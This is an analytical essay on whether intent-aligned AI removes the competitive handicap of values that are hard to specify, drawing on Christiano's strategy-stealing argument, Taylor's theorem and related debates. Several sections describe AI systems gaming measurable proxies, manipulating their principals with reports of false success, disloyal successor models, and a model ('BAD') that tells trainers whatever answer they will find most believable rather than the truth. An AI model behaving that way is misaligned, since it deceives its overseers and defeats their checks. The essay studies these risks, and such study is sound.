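# Whether intent-aligned AI removes the disadvantage of values that are hard to specify

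## The question, its terms and an example

AI alignment is research on getting artificial intelligence (AI) systems to pursue what people want from them. Much of the worry in the field is about AI systems with goals of their own. Paul Christiano, who once ran the language model alignment team at the AI company OpenAI, described the stereotypical bad case in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. In that case, an AI system wants there to be many paperclips in the long run, people want human flourishing, and the future becomes a compromise between the two. People may get very little out of the compromise if the AI system is much more competent than they are.

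Suppose researchers solve that problem, and every AI system tries to do what its principal wants. A principal is the person or group an AI system acts for. Principals will still want different things, and some of those things are much easier to describe, count and pay for. It is a separate question whether principals with simple goals would then keep an advantage over the rest.

Two hypothetical principals, Ada and Ben, have equal resources and use the same AI system. Ada wants as many crystals of one kind as possible, and a machine can count them. Ben wants a flourishing society. He can name parts of it, such as health, friendship and fair courts, but he cannot yet fully define it and expects to revise his list after more thought. Crystals and flourishing are their final values, the things they want for their own sake. Both also want money, but only as a means.

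Ordinary contracts show the disadvantage Ben might face. Ada can pay a supplier for each crystal delivered, but Ben cannot pay anyone per unit of flourishing. If he pays a contractor for each clinic opened, the contractor may open clinics that nobody visits. An AI system trained to increase a number might serve Ada better than Ben for the same reason. On the hopeful view, this disadvantage stops mattering in competition once the system is trying to help, because Ben can have it gather resources now and decide later how to use them.

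### What "trying to do what the principal wants" means

*Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) defines an AI system A as aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." The more specific name for this property is intent alignment. The hopeful view relies on this definition.

Christiano illustrated the definition with an example in which A thinks that H likes apples and goes to the store to buy some, but H really prefers oranges. Christiano still calls A aligned. Philosophers distinguish two readings of a phrase like "trying to get what H wants". On the *de re* reading, "what H wants" refers to oranges, and A is not trying to get oranges. On the *de dicto* reading, which Christiano's definition uses, A is trying to get whatever fits the description "what H wants", but is wrong about what fits it. An aligned system would also try to do what H wants when deciding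 whether to ask H a question. It would consider how much the choice matters to H, how confident it is in its guess and how annoying the question would be, and it could misjudge whether to ask.

Ben's system has more to guess about what he wants, so it has many chances to make a mistake like buying the apples, while Ada's has few. Ben's system might assume that a society flourishes when everybody has a job, and fill a region with factories, when Ben would have cared more about people having time for one another. It would still be aligned with Ben by the definition. Assuming that both systems are intent-aligned therefore doesn't settle how well they guess what Ada and Ben want.

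Christiano's definition covers an assistant's motive, but not its knowledge, its ability or the outcome of its actions. An assistant who knew everything about H would be a better assistant, but not a more aligned one. In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Evan Hubinger (2020) calls a system impact-aligned if it takes no actions that people would judge bad. He states that a system will be impact-aligned if it is intent-aligned and also pursues its objective effectively in conditions unlike those of its training. Hubinger defines intent alignment differently from Christiano, by whether people would find it acceptable if the system perfectly pursued the objective its behavior reveals. Motive and competence are also not always easy to separate. A reviewer of Hubinger's post gave the example of an AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous AI, and could not say in what sense that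 researcher lacked competence.

A bad outcome is also poor evidence of a bad motive. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Judged by what people knew and intended at the time, the system did nothing wrong, and harm that transformers caused decades later would not change that. Großmann advises establishing the intention before looking at the outcome, which is easier for Ada than for Ben. Großmann points out that an intention can be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome that the user would have endorsed. For Ada, all of these mean more crystals. Ben might instruct the system to lower unemployment, have the broader goal of helping people feel useful, expect shorter lines at the food bank, and not endorse any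 of the result once he sees it.

Many researchers use the word "alignment" for something wider. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) found three ideals under that name in the machine learning literature, and argue that moving towards one can mean moving away from another. Under the ideal they call task reliability, a system is misaligned to the extent that its work falls short of the best possible, so the apples would count as a failure. Under social judiciousness, Ada's system would be misaligned if its crystal works made society worse, however well it served Ada. Takeover avoidance concerns systems that optimize for undesirable effects in the real world. If "aligned" meant "successful", Ben's handicap would vanish by definition and there would be nothing to investigate. In Christiano's narrow sense, an AI system can be wholly on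 Ben's side and still do less for Ben than its twin does for Ada.

### Three ways for a goal to be hard to specify

People who call a goal hard to specify may mean that its full description is long, that the person who holds it has trouble communicating it, or that it is hard to tell whether it has been met. These difficulties often occur together, but a goal can have one without the others.

Length is the easiest of them to define. Computer scientists measure it as algorithmic complexity, the size of the shortest program that picks the thing out. Ada's goal scores very low. If the crystals are diamonds, Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, a page on a reference site about AI alignment, supplies nearly the whole description: count the carbon atoms that are bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and add up the time that each of them spends in that state. In symbols, the quantity to maximize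 is

U = Σᵢ τᵢ

where τᵢ is the time that carbon atom *i* spends bonded in this way.

A full description of Ben's goal would probably be very long. Arbital's *Complexity of value* sets out the thesis that the things people value for their own sake, such as health, friendship, truth, freedom and adventure, do not reduce to one another, and that no short rule generates them all. Leaving out even a small part of the description is unsafe, because a system working from 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte description might provide everything that makes a life go well except a conscious being to live it.

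A short goal can still be hard to specify. Arbital presented the diamond maximizer as an unsolved problem even for a programmer with unlimited computing power. Some of the difficulty comes from the machine having to reason about itself and other agents. The rest comes from defining "carbon". Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains that a carbon atom has a nucleus with six protons, a proton consists of quarks, and quarks may consist of something undiscovered. Even a programmer who knew exactly what diamond is might not know how to identify it in the machine's own model of the world.

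Ada can get around this by holding up a crystal and saying "more of these" to a system that understands speech and is trying to do what Ada wants. The system then has to work out what Ada means, and Ada never has to define carbon. Ben can similarly ask for "the society I would want if I had thought about it properly", which is a short request even if a full description of that society would be long. The complexity thesis does not rule this out, because it denies only that there is a simple "non-meta" solution, in which programmers write the goal itself into the machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, had already recommended an indirect approach, detailed learning from human values, in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011).

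After pointing at a goal, a person still has to explain it. In an example on Arbital, someone tries to explain worthwhile happiness to an AI system. The system first proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure center. After more explanation, it proposes a person in a simulated world. Told that relationships should be real, it asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer leads to another question, and Ben will not have an answer ready for all of them. Ada would need a conversation like this too, though a shorter one. A commenter on Arbital's page argued that even if every human were certain of wanting only diamond, people would not be in a position to commit irrevocably to one written specification of it any time soon. The commenter doubted that complexity beyond that point makes much difference to what one should do. If that is right, Ada and Ben both have to rely on a system that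 works out what they mean, and the gap between them is smaller than the lengths of their goals suggest.

Checking the result is a separate difficulty. This is also usually easy for Ada, since anyone can weigh a heap of crystals, but not always. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes a diamond in a vault, a set of cameras, and an AI system that predicts what the cameras will show. The predicted pictures are the same whether the diamond stays where it is or somebody tampers with the cameras or leaves a fake in its place. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, note more generally that some futures look excellent on camera but are catastrophic. Ada's count likewise depends on the accuracy of her instruments. Ben can also count some things, such as infant deaths. It is much harder to establish whether citizens are content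 or merely afraid to complain, and it may take thirty years to find out whether a school reform was wise.

Small changes to the example show more clearly that a goal can have one of these difficulties without the others. If Ada wanted one crystal with ten thousand flaws at listed positions, the description would be long, but Ada could hand it over as a file and a scanner could check the crystal against it. If Ben wanted a society in which no judge ever takes a bribe, the goal would be short and easy to understand, but Ben could hardly confirm that it had been met. Ben might also find it fairly easy to recognize a good town after living there for a month, without having been able to say beforehand what would make it good.

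Economists have long studied the related problem of a principal who hires an agent and cannot watch everything the agent does. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) applies this principal-agent framework to AI and traces misalignment to either a mis-specified objective or a difference in information between the principal and the system. Mis-specification is mainly a failure to state the goal correctly, and unequal information makes checking hard. The paper does not list the length of a goal's description as a separate condition, which seems right, because a long description hurts Ben only when it makes the goal harder to convey or verify.

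### Two tests

Ben could end up worse off than Ada in two ways. His share of influence might shrink until Ada decides most things, or he might keep half of all influence but achieve little with it.

The influence in question is flexible influence: money, knowledge, position and other means that serve many ends, so that their holder can decide later what to do with them. The term comes from Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, an essay about the assumption that any strategy for gaining long-run influence can be copied by a similarly sized group with other values. Wei Dai, in the discussion under the essay, complained that people slid between this claim and a stronger one, that capturing such influence would also lead to an acceptable outcome. Dai suggested separate terms for the two. For Ada and Ben they become separate tests:

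- **Share.** Does Ben keep an equal share of influence?
- **Yield.** Does Ben get as much of what Ben wants from each unit of influence as Ada gets of what Ada wants?

Crystals and flourishing have no common unit, so each principal's yield has to be a fraction of the most that the same influence could have achieved for that principal. If each unit of influence achieves as much as the one before, a principal's result is roughly *s* × *y*, where *s* is the principal's share and *y* is the yield. Suppose that Ada and Ben both keep a share of 0.5, but Ada's yield is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.4. Ada's result is 0.45 and Ben's is 0.20, although Ben has lost no share to competition. Ben's result would also be about 0.20 if Ben's yield were 0.9 but Ben's share had fallen to 0.22. Ben needs a system that understands Ben better in the first case and one that is better at making money in the second.

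The claim that complexity stops mattering competitively is about share. It can be true while Ben's yield stays low, and a good outcome for Ben needs both share and yield. Dai's example of how they might diverge was that timing may be critical. If Ben's flourishing society includes a language whose last speakers are dying now, influence that he saves for later will not bring it back. An AI system is value-neutral if it gives no set of final values an advantage over another. A system could be value-neutral in how it builds up its principals' wealth but not in how it spends that wealth for them, which is one reason to measure share and yield separately.

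The yield also depends on what counts as "what Ben wants", a phrase that Christiano admitted in 2018 was even more problematic than "trying". In the 2019 discussion, Christiano distinguished preferences as elicited, roughly what a person says when asked, from preferences on reflection, what the person would want after adequate thought and information. Christiano usually means the latter, but allows that no particular process of reflection is sure to capture them. If Ben asks for full employment, gets it, and regrets it ten years later, the yield was high by the first standard and low by the second. The second standard is the one that matters for Ben, and it is harder to measure. Ben has to spend time and money working out those preferences while Ada can invest hers, so trying to raise Ben's yield can reduce his share.

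## The argument that a faithful AI removes the handicap of complex values

The argument that Ben can keep his share comes mainly from Christiano's 2019 essay. The essay starts with people competing against AI systems, but its argument also applies to people competing with one another. Christiano supposes that unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals of its own, controls 1% of the world's resources and that people control the other 99%. People might hope to decide what happens to at least 99% of the universe's resources, but they could lose most of them if the AI is better at turning a small holding into a large one.

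The argument for hope is based on symmetry. Suppose people split into 99 groups, each with as much influence as the AI and equally effective at gaining more. The AI then has no advantage over any group, so all 100 parties should end up with equal influence, and people should have 99% of the total.

### The symmetry theorem

Jessica Taylor (2017), in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, proved a version of this. In a unit-sum game, *n* players each choose an action and then divide a prize of fixed size. No share *s* is negative, and the shares add up to the whole:

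s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ = 1

The shares may also depend on a fact about the world that no player knows. The game is symmetric if players who swap actions also swap shares, so that no player starts with an advantage. Taylor's theorem concerns a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number above 1. If the coalition knows the probabilities with which its opponents choose their actions, it can expect at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the prize, whatever the unknown fact is.

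To prove this, Taylor divides the large coalition into *k* − 1 groups, each the size of the opposing side. Each group draws its actions independently, using the same probabilities as the opponents. By symmetry, all *k* parties can expect an equal share of the one prize, so the opponents can expect at most 1/*k*. Christiano's example is the case where *k* is 100. When *k* is 2, the parties are Ada and Ben, who each have half of the resources. If Ben draws his actions from the same probabilities as Ada, he can expect half of the prize without understanding why her plan works.

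The theorem gives minorities no such guarantee. In another of Taylor's games, the players who pick the most popular action split the prize. With 100 players and 100 possible actions, a coalition of 51 can pick one action at random and all take it. Each outsider has one chance in 100 of guessing that action, so the 49 outsiders together expect less than 1% of the prize. The theorem would therefore give Ben little assurance if most of the world's wealth belonged to people like Ada. A commenter on Taylor's post added that the bound for majorities cannot be improved in general, because in some games a coalition with just under two thirds of the players can get no more than half.

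Real competitors also start in different circumstances. If Ada owns a mine beside a harbor, "ship ore from the harbor" is a good plan for her but useless to Ben, who lives inland. Taylor suggests treating an action as a rule for choosing a plan based on one's circumstances, such as "sell whatever your location makes cheap", but does not find it obvious how to interpret another party's behavior as following such a rule.

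The fixed prize is another simplification. Christiano defends it by arguing that what anyone can achieve in the very long run depends mostly on facts about distant stars, which nobody can influence yet. Settling space sooner would bring in more resources, but today's decisions shift the date by only decades, while astronomical events take billions of years. Decisions today would then mostly change how much weight each set of preferences gets, unless they cause extinction. That exception is important, because if conflict can destroy the resources being fought over, the total is no longer fixed and Taylor's proof does not apply.

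### Copying a strategy and keeping the proceeds flexible

Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption extends this symmetry from simple games to every strategy that an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future. The name comes from a proof in game theory that in some symmetric games the second player has no sure way to win, because the first player could have used the same method. For this to work, Ben's AI system only needs to be as good as Ada's at finding plans, so neither has to spy on the other.

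Copying helps people only if it gives them flexible influence, because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. If Ada's system turns a mountain into crystals, Ben gains nothing by doing the same to another mountain. He can usefully copy the purchase of a mountain, since he can later mine it, sell it or turn it into a park.

Gathering resources is the easiest strategy to copy. As Christiano puts it, the aligned AI can do what the unaligned one does, except that the money goes into a different bank account. Strategies that depend on allies are harder to copy. If Ada prefers to work with people who share her values, Ben can do the same only if his values are at least as common as hers. Some strategies may be impossible to copy, such as a maneuver in a parliament whose obscure rules happen to favor one set of values. To copy it, the losing side would have needed to set up a different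 parliament beforehand.

The argument depends most on the premise that AI is aligned. If every sufficiently smart AI inevitably wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would be an excellent plan for anyone who wanted paperclips, but people with other values could not copy that plan to get what they wanted. Christiano considers a failure of alignment the most important way the assumption could be false. A milder failure, in which developers could make AI systems pursue only things that a machine can count, would still hurt Ben, because his AI would open empty clinics while Ada's helped her get what she wanted.

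Ben can give an intent-aligned system an instruction that does not mention flourishing: "Put me in the best position to act on whatever I decide in thirty years. Keep me informed, and let me stop you." Ada can give hers the same instruction. If each starts with $100 million and both systems earn 5% a year, each person has about $432 million after thirty years. The two systems make the same investments, do the same research and take the same precautions against theft, so an observer who read their records could not tell which system worked for whom. The instructions first differ after the thirty years, when Ada orders crystals and Ben, who has had that time to think about his choices, starts to fund schools and courts.

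The argument shows only that Ben's share is protected, not his yield, though the delay gives him time to find out what he wants before he has to commit.

### What the argument needs

For Ada and Ben to finish level, at least four things have to be true besides the alignment of their systems:

- They have equal access to AI, and it is equally good at the work that each of them needs.
- The same intermediate goals, such as money, knowledge and safety, serve both of them.
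- Both are willing to wait before they spend.
- Neither gains a competitive advantage simply from holding a particular final value.

Two people who pay the same price for the same model may still not have equal access in the sense the argument needs. The model might be excellent at tasks whose results its developers could check during training, and mediocre at others. Ben would be at a disadvantage if he depended on those other tasks to gain influence.

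The premise about intermediate goals has had the most formal study. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) asks whether power is a convergent instrumental goal, meaning something useful for a wide range of final goals. Tarsney treats each of an agent's options as a set of lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. A person with more money can choose from more lotteries. If one option's set extends beyond another's in every direction, any agent that maximizes expected utility and is not indifferent among all outcomes will almost certainly prefer the larger set, because it can always use the extra room to shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Ada and Ben would make the same choice, even though they want different things.

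Options rarely line up so neatly. Most choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power that agents with most goals would pursue can rank every pair of options. An example shows how a larger menu can fail to attract. Let one option give a 1/2 chance of crystals, a 1/3 chance of flourishing and a 1/6 chance of ruin. The other option offers a choice between two lotteries, with these chances:

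| | Crystals | Flourishing | Ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single lottery | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Menu, choice A | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Menu, choice B | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

The menu gives more power than the single lottery by a measure that doesn't distinguish between outcomes. But anyone who prefers crystals to flourishing should take the lottery, and anyone with the opposite preference should take the menu, so Ada and Ben choose differently before either has spent anything.

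The argument works best for means that are easy to exchange, above all money. Tarsney notes that even the claim that money or computing power helps with every end involves a good deal of idealization. The results are more predictive for agents with a real chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Such an agent could bring about almost any outcome, so it has less reason to care which possibilities it gives up on the way.

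Waiting also means giving up things people want now. In Christiano's example, an AI with 1% of resources spends all of them on influencing the future, while people spend only a tenth of theirs on it and enjoy the rest. The AI would then end up with roughly 10% of the influence. Christiano treats this as a one-time loss, which a majority might partly recover by taxing savers. He also suggests counting only the part of each person's preferences that concerns the long run. That is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of AI, but it leaves out something Ben may care about a great deal. If he wants people to flourish this decade, it makes sense for him to spend money on clinics now, but he will still fall behind Ada if she can wait for her crystals.

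### How far Christiano trusts the assumption

Christiano writes that strategy-stealing "isn't really true", but considers it a good enough approximation to act on while looking for the places where it breaks. The essay names eleven:

| Possible failure | How it could happen | Assessment in the essay |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | Smart AI can serve only some goals | The most important failure |
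| Value drift over generations | Descendants want different things from their ancestors | Not a great worry |
| Other alignment problems | Effective institutions are easier to build around some values, such as short-term metrics | A real problem, but less worrying than AI alignment |
| Human fragility | AI that serves people has to keep them alive | Extreme protection is workable but unpleasant |
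| Persuasion as fragility | A rival changes what the principal wants | Isolation would help, at a high cost |
| Asymmetric persuasion | Some values are easier to argue for | More important than fragility |
| Value-sensitive bargaining | A minority makes threats that a majority cannot copy | No strong view; possibly serious |
| Recklessness | Some principals accept risks that others refuse | Probably minor |
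| Short-term unity and coordination | Principals with explicit goals cooperate more easily | Probably minor |
| Simulations | Some influence may run through simulated civilizations | No particular reason to expect a failure |
| Other preferences | People care about more than long-run influence | Mostly minor, though without much confidence |

Several of these would happen to Ada as easily as to Ben. Coordination is different, because simple goals have an advantage there even among people with perfectly faithful AI. If Ada meets somebody who wants a different crystal, the two can pool their wealth and write down a compromise, such as equal weights of each crystal. Ben could also pool his wealth with somebody who has another idea of a good society, but neither could write down the terms, so they would need some way of governing their joint wealth until they could.

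Christiano thinks people who want flexible influence have acceptable substitutes for an explicit compromise. Ten partners could hold a lottery for control of the whole fund, which leaves each with the same expected holding as before. They could also divide the proceeds equally, or keep a right to vote down certain uses. Many of these arrangements work much better among people who trust each other or expect to want similar things. Ben might accept a lottery with nine people who share his general outlook, but he would be foolish to enter one if the others might use the whole fund to persecute him.

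Christiano thinks the approximation matters because it makes the goal of alignment research easier to reach. Researchers would need to build AI that lets people compete for influence on equal terms, but they would not need to write down human values, which people could work out later. Christiano adds that besides copying a minority's strategy, a majority can stop the minority from doing something bad.

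### Whether competition will keep selecting values

*Why might the future be good?* (Christiano, 2013) argued that the historical advantage of simple goals such as growth and reproduction may not last. Companies that chase growth often displace companies that don't, and evolution has filled the world with creatures that eat and multiply, which seems to suggest that complex values are a handicap. But anyone who cares about the future has a reason to survive, gather resources and resist attack. A person who wants a universe full of happy people would therefore expand before trying to make people happy, just as a rival who wants only copies of himself would expand first.

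On this account, competition has selected among values because living things plan badly. Animals do not reason backwards from distant goals, so they gather food and have offspring only if they have drives to do so. Similarly, organizations that value expansion for its own sake expand more readily than those that have to be persuaded. Values also change in transmission. Parents cannot make children who want exactly what they want, and a foundation slowly takes on the values of the staff it can hire. A system that could plan far ahead and pass its goals on intact would have neither weakness. Christiano expected selection among such systems to stop depending on their values and to favor patience instead, so that people who care what happens in a thousand years would gradually gain influence relative to people who don't.

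*Should we expect the future to be good?*, a critique of that essay, questions whether patience is enough. It models the spread of values with the replicator equation, which biologists and game theorists use to track how groups grow or shrink within a population:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here *xᵢ* is the share of group *i*, *fᵢ* is the rate at which the group spreads, and *f̄* is the population average. A group's share grows only while its rate is above the average. In one run, 1% of people at the start are patient and share Christiano's values, with a rate of 1.5. Another 0.2% are fanatics with a rate of 1.8, and everyone else has a rate of 1. The patient group rises to just over 20% of the population and then shrinks as the fanatics take over.

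The rates are illustrative, so the run isn't a forecast, but it makes the objection precise. Fanatics can be patient too, and a group that spreads faster than average today may fall below average once a faster group has grown. Another argument in the same critique is that careful people may hold back from drastic action because they know how little they understand its consequences and their own values. This describes Ben fairly well, and a faithful system would respect his hesitation. Ada is less hesitant, so her system would hold back less.

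Another counter-argument is that checking the loyalty of an AI's successors may slow growth. An AI system that keeps growing has to copy itself or design better versions, and its principal needs assurance that each version is still loyal. A principal who doesn't mind what the successors want can skip the checks. If skipping them allowed even 1% more growth with every generation, the advantage would compound, and after a hundred generations that principal would be 2.7 times as wealthy as one who ran the checks.

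The work of checking each new generation's loyalty might shrink instead. A very capable system might find a reliable method once and then reuse it with little effort, and it would have a strong reason to try, since it could lose everything to a disloyal successor. But each generation would also be more capable than the last and perhaps built quite differently, so old methods might fail on it. Nobody knows which effect would be larger. Either way, Ada and Ben would both have to do the checks, and Ben would fall behind Ada only if loyalty to him were harder to verify than loyalty to her.

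### The cost of pointing and the cost of content

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the risks of AI, gave a talk in July 2025 on whether good values can survive competition. He distinguished between labor, the values that direct it, and what those values concern. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labor, the parents supply the values, and the children are what the parents value. Carlsmith expects human labor to become hopelessly uncompetitive with advanced AI, but human values could remain competitive if AI systems did the work on people's behalf.

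Carlsmith distinguished two ways that values could still put their holders at a competitive disadvantage. The first is that pointing AI at good values might be difficult, because goodness is harder to measure than, say, clicks on a website. The second comes from the content of the values, and it remains even when the AI understands them perfectly. If Ben refuses to lie to his business partners and Ada cares only about crystals, Ben's system will turn down profitable deals that Ada's accepts. Better alignment does not reduce this second disadvantage, and in fact ensures that Ben has it, because a faithful system will not secretly lie for him.

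Carlsmith's starkest example is a value system he compared to locusts. Its holders want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, and have no further use for what they take. They might burn nearly all of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. A principal who wanted to build something with the galaxy could not copy this strategy without destroying the resources that made the race worthwhile.

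Both sides in an ordinary arms race would prefer smaller arsenals and could in principle agree on them, but locusts want to burn resources and so have no reason to agree. How much they would gain from burning resources depends on unresolved physics. If whoever reaches a galaxy first can defend it with few resources, locusts could not easily take galaxies that others had already settled. Carlsmith also acknowledged that choosing the rival value system in this way makes it easy to find a case where strategy-stealing fails. He still thought that the best futures would probably require limits on this kind of competition, but warned that the power to impose them would itself be dangerous.

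Ada wants matter for crystals, so she loses as much as Ben does when somebody burns a galaxy for speed, and the two of them could agree to go slower. Her goal is easy to specify, but that does not protect her from this loss. A rule against lying is also short and fairly easy to explain, yet it can put its holder at a great disadvantage. How much a value's content handicaps its holder therefore does not depend on how hard the value is to specify. Intent alignment could remove the whole disadvantage of having to convey a goal to an AI without making all values equally competitive. The narrower claim is that a principal loses no share merely because a goal is hard to describe, communicate or check. A fair test would give Ada and Ben the same patience and the same scruples, and then see whether Ben still falls behind.

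## The objection that checkable goals are better supervised

Ben could fall behind Ada even if he is as patient and scrupulous as she is, because of how developers train AI systems. In training, a system attempts many tasks, a person or a program scores each attempt, and software adjusts the system to make high-scoring behavior more likely. A score can reflect only what the scorer can judge. If the scorer cannot tell good advice about a school reform from advice that merely sounds good, the scorer will reward both.

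Developers also need checks to find out whether the training worked. If they have 10,000 short problems with known answers, they can train a system on 9,000 and use the other 1,000 to estimate how often it still fails. They can do neither with advice whose results take thirty years to appear. Most of what Ada wants resembles the short problems, and much of what Ben wants resembles the advice. Developers may therefore be able to build a system that reliably tries to get crystals for Ada long before one that reliably tries to get a flourishing society for Ben.

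### Getting what can be measured

An influential version of this objection is the first part of a story that Christiano told in *What failure looks like* (2019). It begins with a voter named Bob. Somebody who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep the ones that work, or can build a model that predicts Bob's behavior and search for whatever leads to the vote. Neither method helps Bob work out whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. No quick result shows whether that sort of help was any good, so the helper has to understand why it would be. Christiano gives several pairs of this kind:

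| Easier to measure | Harder to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them find out what is true |
| Making them feel less uncertain | Increasing their knowledge |
| Raising the life satisfaction they report | Helping them live a good life |
| Reducing reported crime | Preventing crime |
| Increasing their wealth on paper | Increasing their effective control over resources |

People already find the goals on the left easier to pursue. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap, because it lets people try a huge number of strategies for anything they can measure quickly. In his story, people pursue measurable proxies for what they care about. Police forces try to reduce complaints, and eventually do so by hiding their failures and intimidating citizens. Investors who want to improve the world with their profits end up with advisers who manipulate them into thinking they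 have succeeded. Ben could easily become one of these investors, with a large fortune and reports telling him that society is improving when it is getting worse.

For a while, people can notice such problems and improve the proxies. As the whole system grows more complicated, people can no longer work out the repairs by reasoning, so they leave these to trial and error as well.

Christiano later tied the story directly to competition in an exchange with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, under Ngo's post *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI*. He argued that firms, governments and people with easily measured objectives are more successful, and so control an increasing fraction of resources. He was predicting a wider gap in difficulty between goals, not fiercer competition. If he is right, Ben will have a smaller share of resources as well as getting less from the resources he has.

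The story alone does not refute the hopeful view, because Christiano set it in a world that has failed to solve intent alignment. In a footnote to *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, Sam Clarke (2020) worried that the same thing could happen even with a satisfactory solution, but left that possibility for another time.

Clarke looked at human institutions that run on metrics. American police departments used a system called CompStat to track crime and police activity, and the figures affected officers' pay and promotion. In one year New York's reported crime rate was down 80%, but officers said in interviews that the real fall was only about 40%. Clarke found it plausible that chasing the figures left cities less safe than they would otherwise have been. Universities reward researchers for publishing many papers, which also does some harm, but Clarke thought this system might still do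 more good than harm.

People eventually discovered the manipulation of CompStat. Clarke feared that similar tampering by AI systems would be harder to catch, because people find those systems hard to interpret. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, replied that AI systems are far easier to interpret than humans, though a single system that replaced a whole institution might be harder to understand than the institution had been.

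Late discovery would be a serious problem for Ben, who plans to wait thirty years before he spends. In the 2021 AXRP interview, Christiano said that people might be unable to reverse such changes by then because almost everyone doing anything in the world, including the AI systems, would not want the changes reversed.

### Doubts about the story

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (Grue_Slinky, 2019) replies that people usually find out where a new tool stops being useful and then stop using it there. Its example is the mathematician George Dantzig, who in the late 1940s invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way of solving a large class of optimization problems. He later used it to plan his diet, and the first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he settled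 for a common-sense diet. Grue_Slinky also saw no evidence that the story in "What failure looks like" was coming true by the end of the 2010s, and asked why ease of measurement should matter more than other limits of machine learning, such as its need for large datasets.

One commenter replied that early algorithms only made recommendations, which people could ignore. Dantzig, for example, could read the diet and decline to drink the vinegar. A system that acts on its own may do damage before anyone reviews its plan, and its mistakes may be subtler. Another commenter thought that the story applies only once AI is responsible for perhaps 90% of the economy, which has hardly any precedent. That commenter expected machine learning to overcome most of its other limits, and thought the ability most likely to be missing was doing what people mean rather than what they measure. This was a guess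 about future research, so it doesn't fully answer the critic's question about why measurability deserves special attention.

Tobias Baumann raised a different doubt in the comments under Christiano's story. He argued that human organizations also chase what is easy to measure, and that a machine with general intelligence should be able to pursue other goals too. Christiano answered that machine learning largely consists of trying many things and doing more of what works. He agreed that AI need not always be better at easily measured goals, but added that, in a real sense, getting past this requires "solving alignment". The objection therefore applies to current training methods, and better ones might remove it.

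Developers cannot run thousands of thirty-year projects to see which ones succeed, so they have to train systems on shorter tasks and rely on the lessons carrying over to longer ones. Ngo and Christiano disagreed about how far the lessons would carry over. Ngo expected a system trained this way to acquire a general motivation to follow instructions, which would not favor measurable goals. Christiano thought it could just as naturally learn to do whatever the person giving the instructions would rate highly. The two motives produce the same behavior whenever that person can judge the result. They might produce different behavior on Ben's school reform, and nothing in the training would have shown which motive the system had.

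Ngo also pointed out that developers can put far more resources into each check when they decide whether to keep using a system than when they score millions of training attempts. They could watch a system for a year and withdraw it if things went badly. Christiano expected a smaller difference, since developers could plausibly collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans and train on those. He thought that techniques for getting good behavior on unmeasurable goals would most likely succeed. But he saw no reason why a system that generalized from short tasks to long ones would also generalize from measurable goals to unmeasurable ones, and he called this a wide open empirical question.

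### Facts that training cannot reach

In 2020 Christiano described the difficulty more exactly, using the idea of inaccessible information. Suppose a model predicts very well what Alice will say. It may do so by representing what she is thinking, but that does not mean that anyone can get it to report her thoughts. Christiano calls a piece of information accessible if people can obtain it in one of two ways:

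- **Checking.** They can test the claim themselves, using other accessible information. They can wait and hear what Alice says.
- **Transfer.** The simplest model that gives correct answers they can check also gives correct answers to the further question. A model trained to predict tomorrow might, without more training, predict next year.

Information is inaccessible if people cannot check it. People can check what a bank statement shows and whether an argument convinces them, but they may be unable to check how much money they really have or whether the argument is correct.

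A commenter observed that even a correct answer obtained by transfer is of little use to people who cannot tell it from an incorrect one. If many principals rely on transfer anyway, those whose values happen to transfer will gain an advantage over the rest. Ben's values could fail to transfer, leaving him at a disadvantage even if no developer intended it.

Christiano connected this to strategy-stealing. Suppose an AI system could follow a plan A that leads to a great many paperclips. People would like a matching plan, A\*, that leads to human flourishing in the long run without falling behind in the meantime. They can use A\* only if they can recognize it. If "A leads to paperclips" is accessible and "A\* leads to flourishing" is not, an AI system can find and follow A while people overlook A\*.

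Trainers might try to make the model report what it has worked out. Christiano compared models that could result. One, M, answers only questions that people can check. Another, M\*, contains everything in M plus the machinery needed to put hidden facts into words, so it can correctly explain what Alice is thinking. Trainers can tell the two apart by demanding a detailed and consistent answer to every question, which M cannot give.

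The third model, which Christiano named BAD, passes that test as well. Let *L*(*x*, *y*) be the loss, or training penalty, for answering question *x* with *y*. BAD gives whichever answer it predicts will have the lowest penalty:

BAD(x) = the answer y for which L(x, y) is smallest

If its predictions are accurate, then for every question

L(x, BAD(x)) ≤ L(x, M\*(x))

Training that selects for low penalties therefore does not favor M\*. BAD gives the true answer when trainers can check it, because a false one would be penalized, and otherwise gives the answer they will find most believable. If true answers sometimes look wrong to trainers, BAD incurs lower penalties than M\*. BAD may also be the simpler model, since it only has to predict which answer will please its trainer instead of whether Alice is happy.

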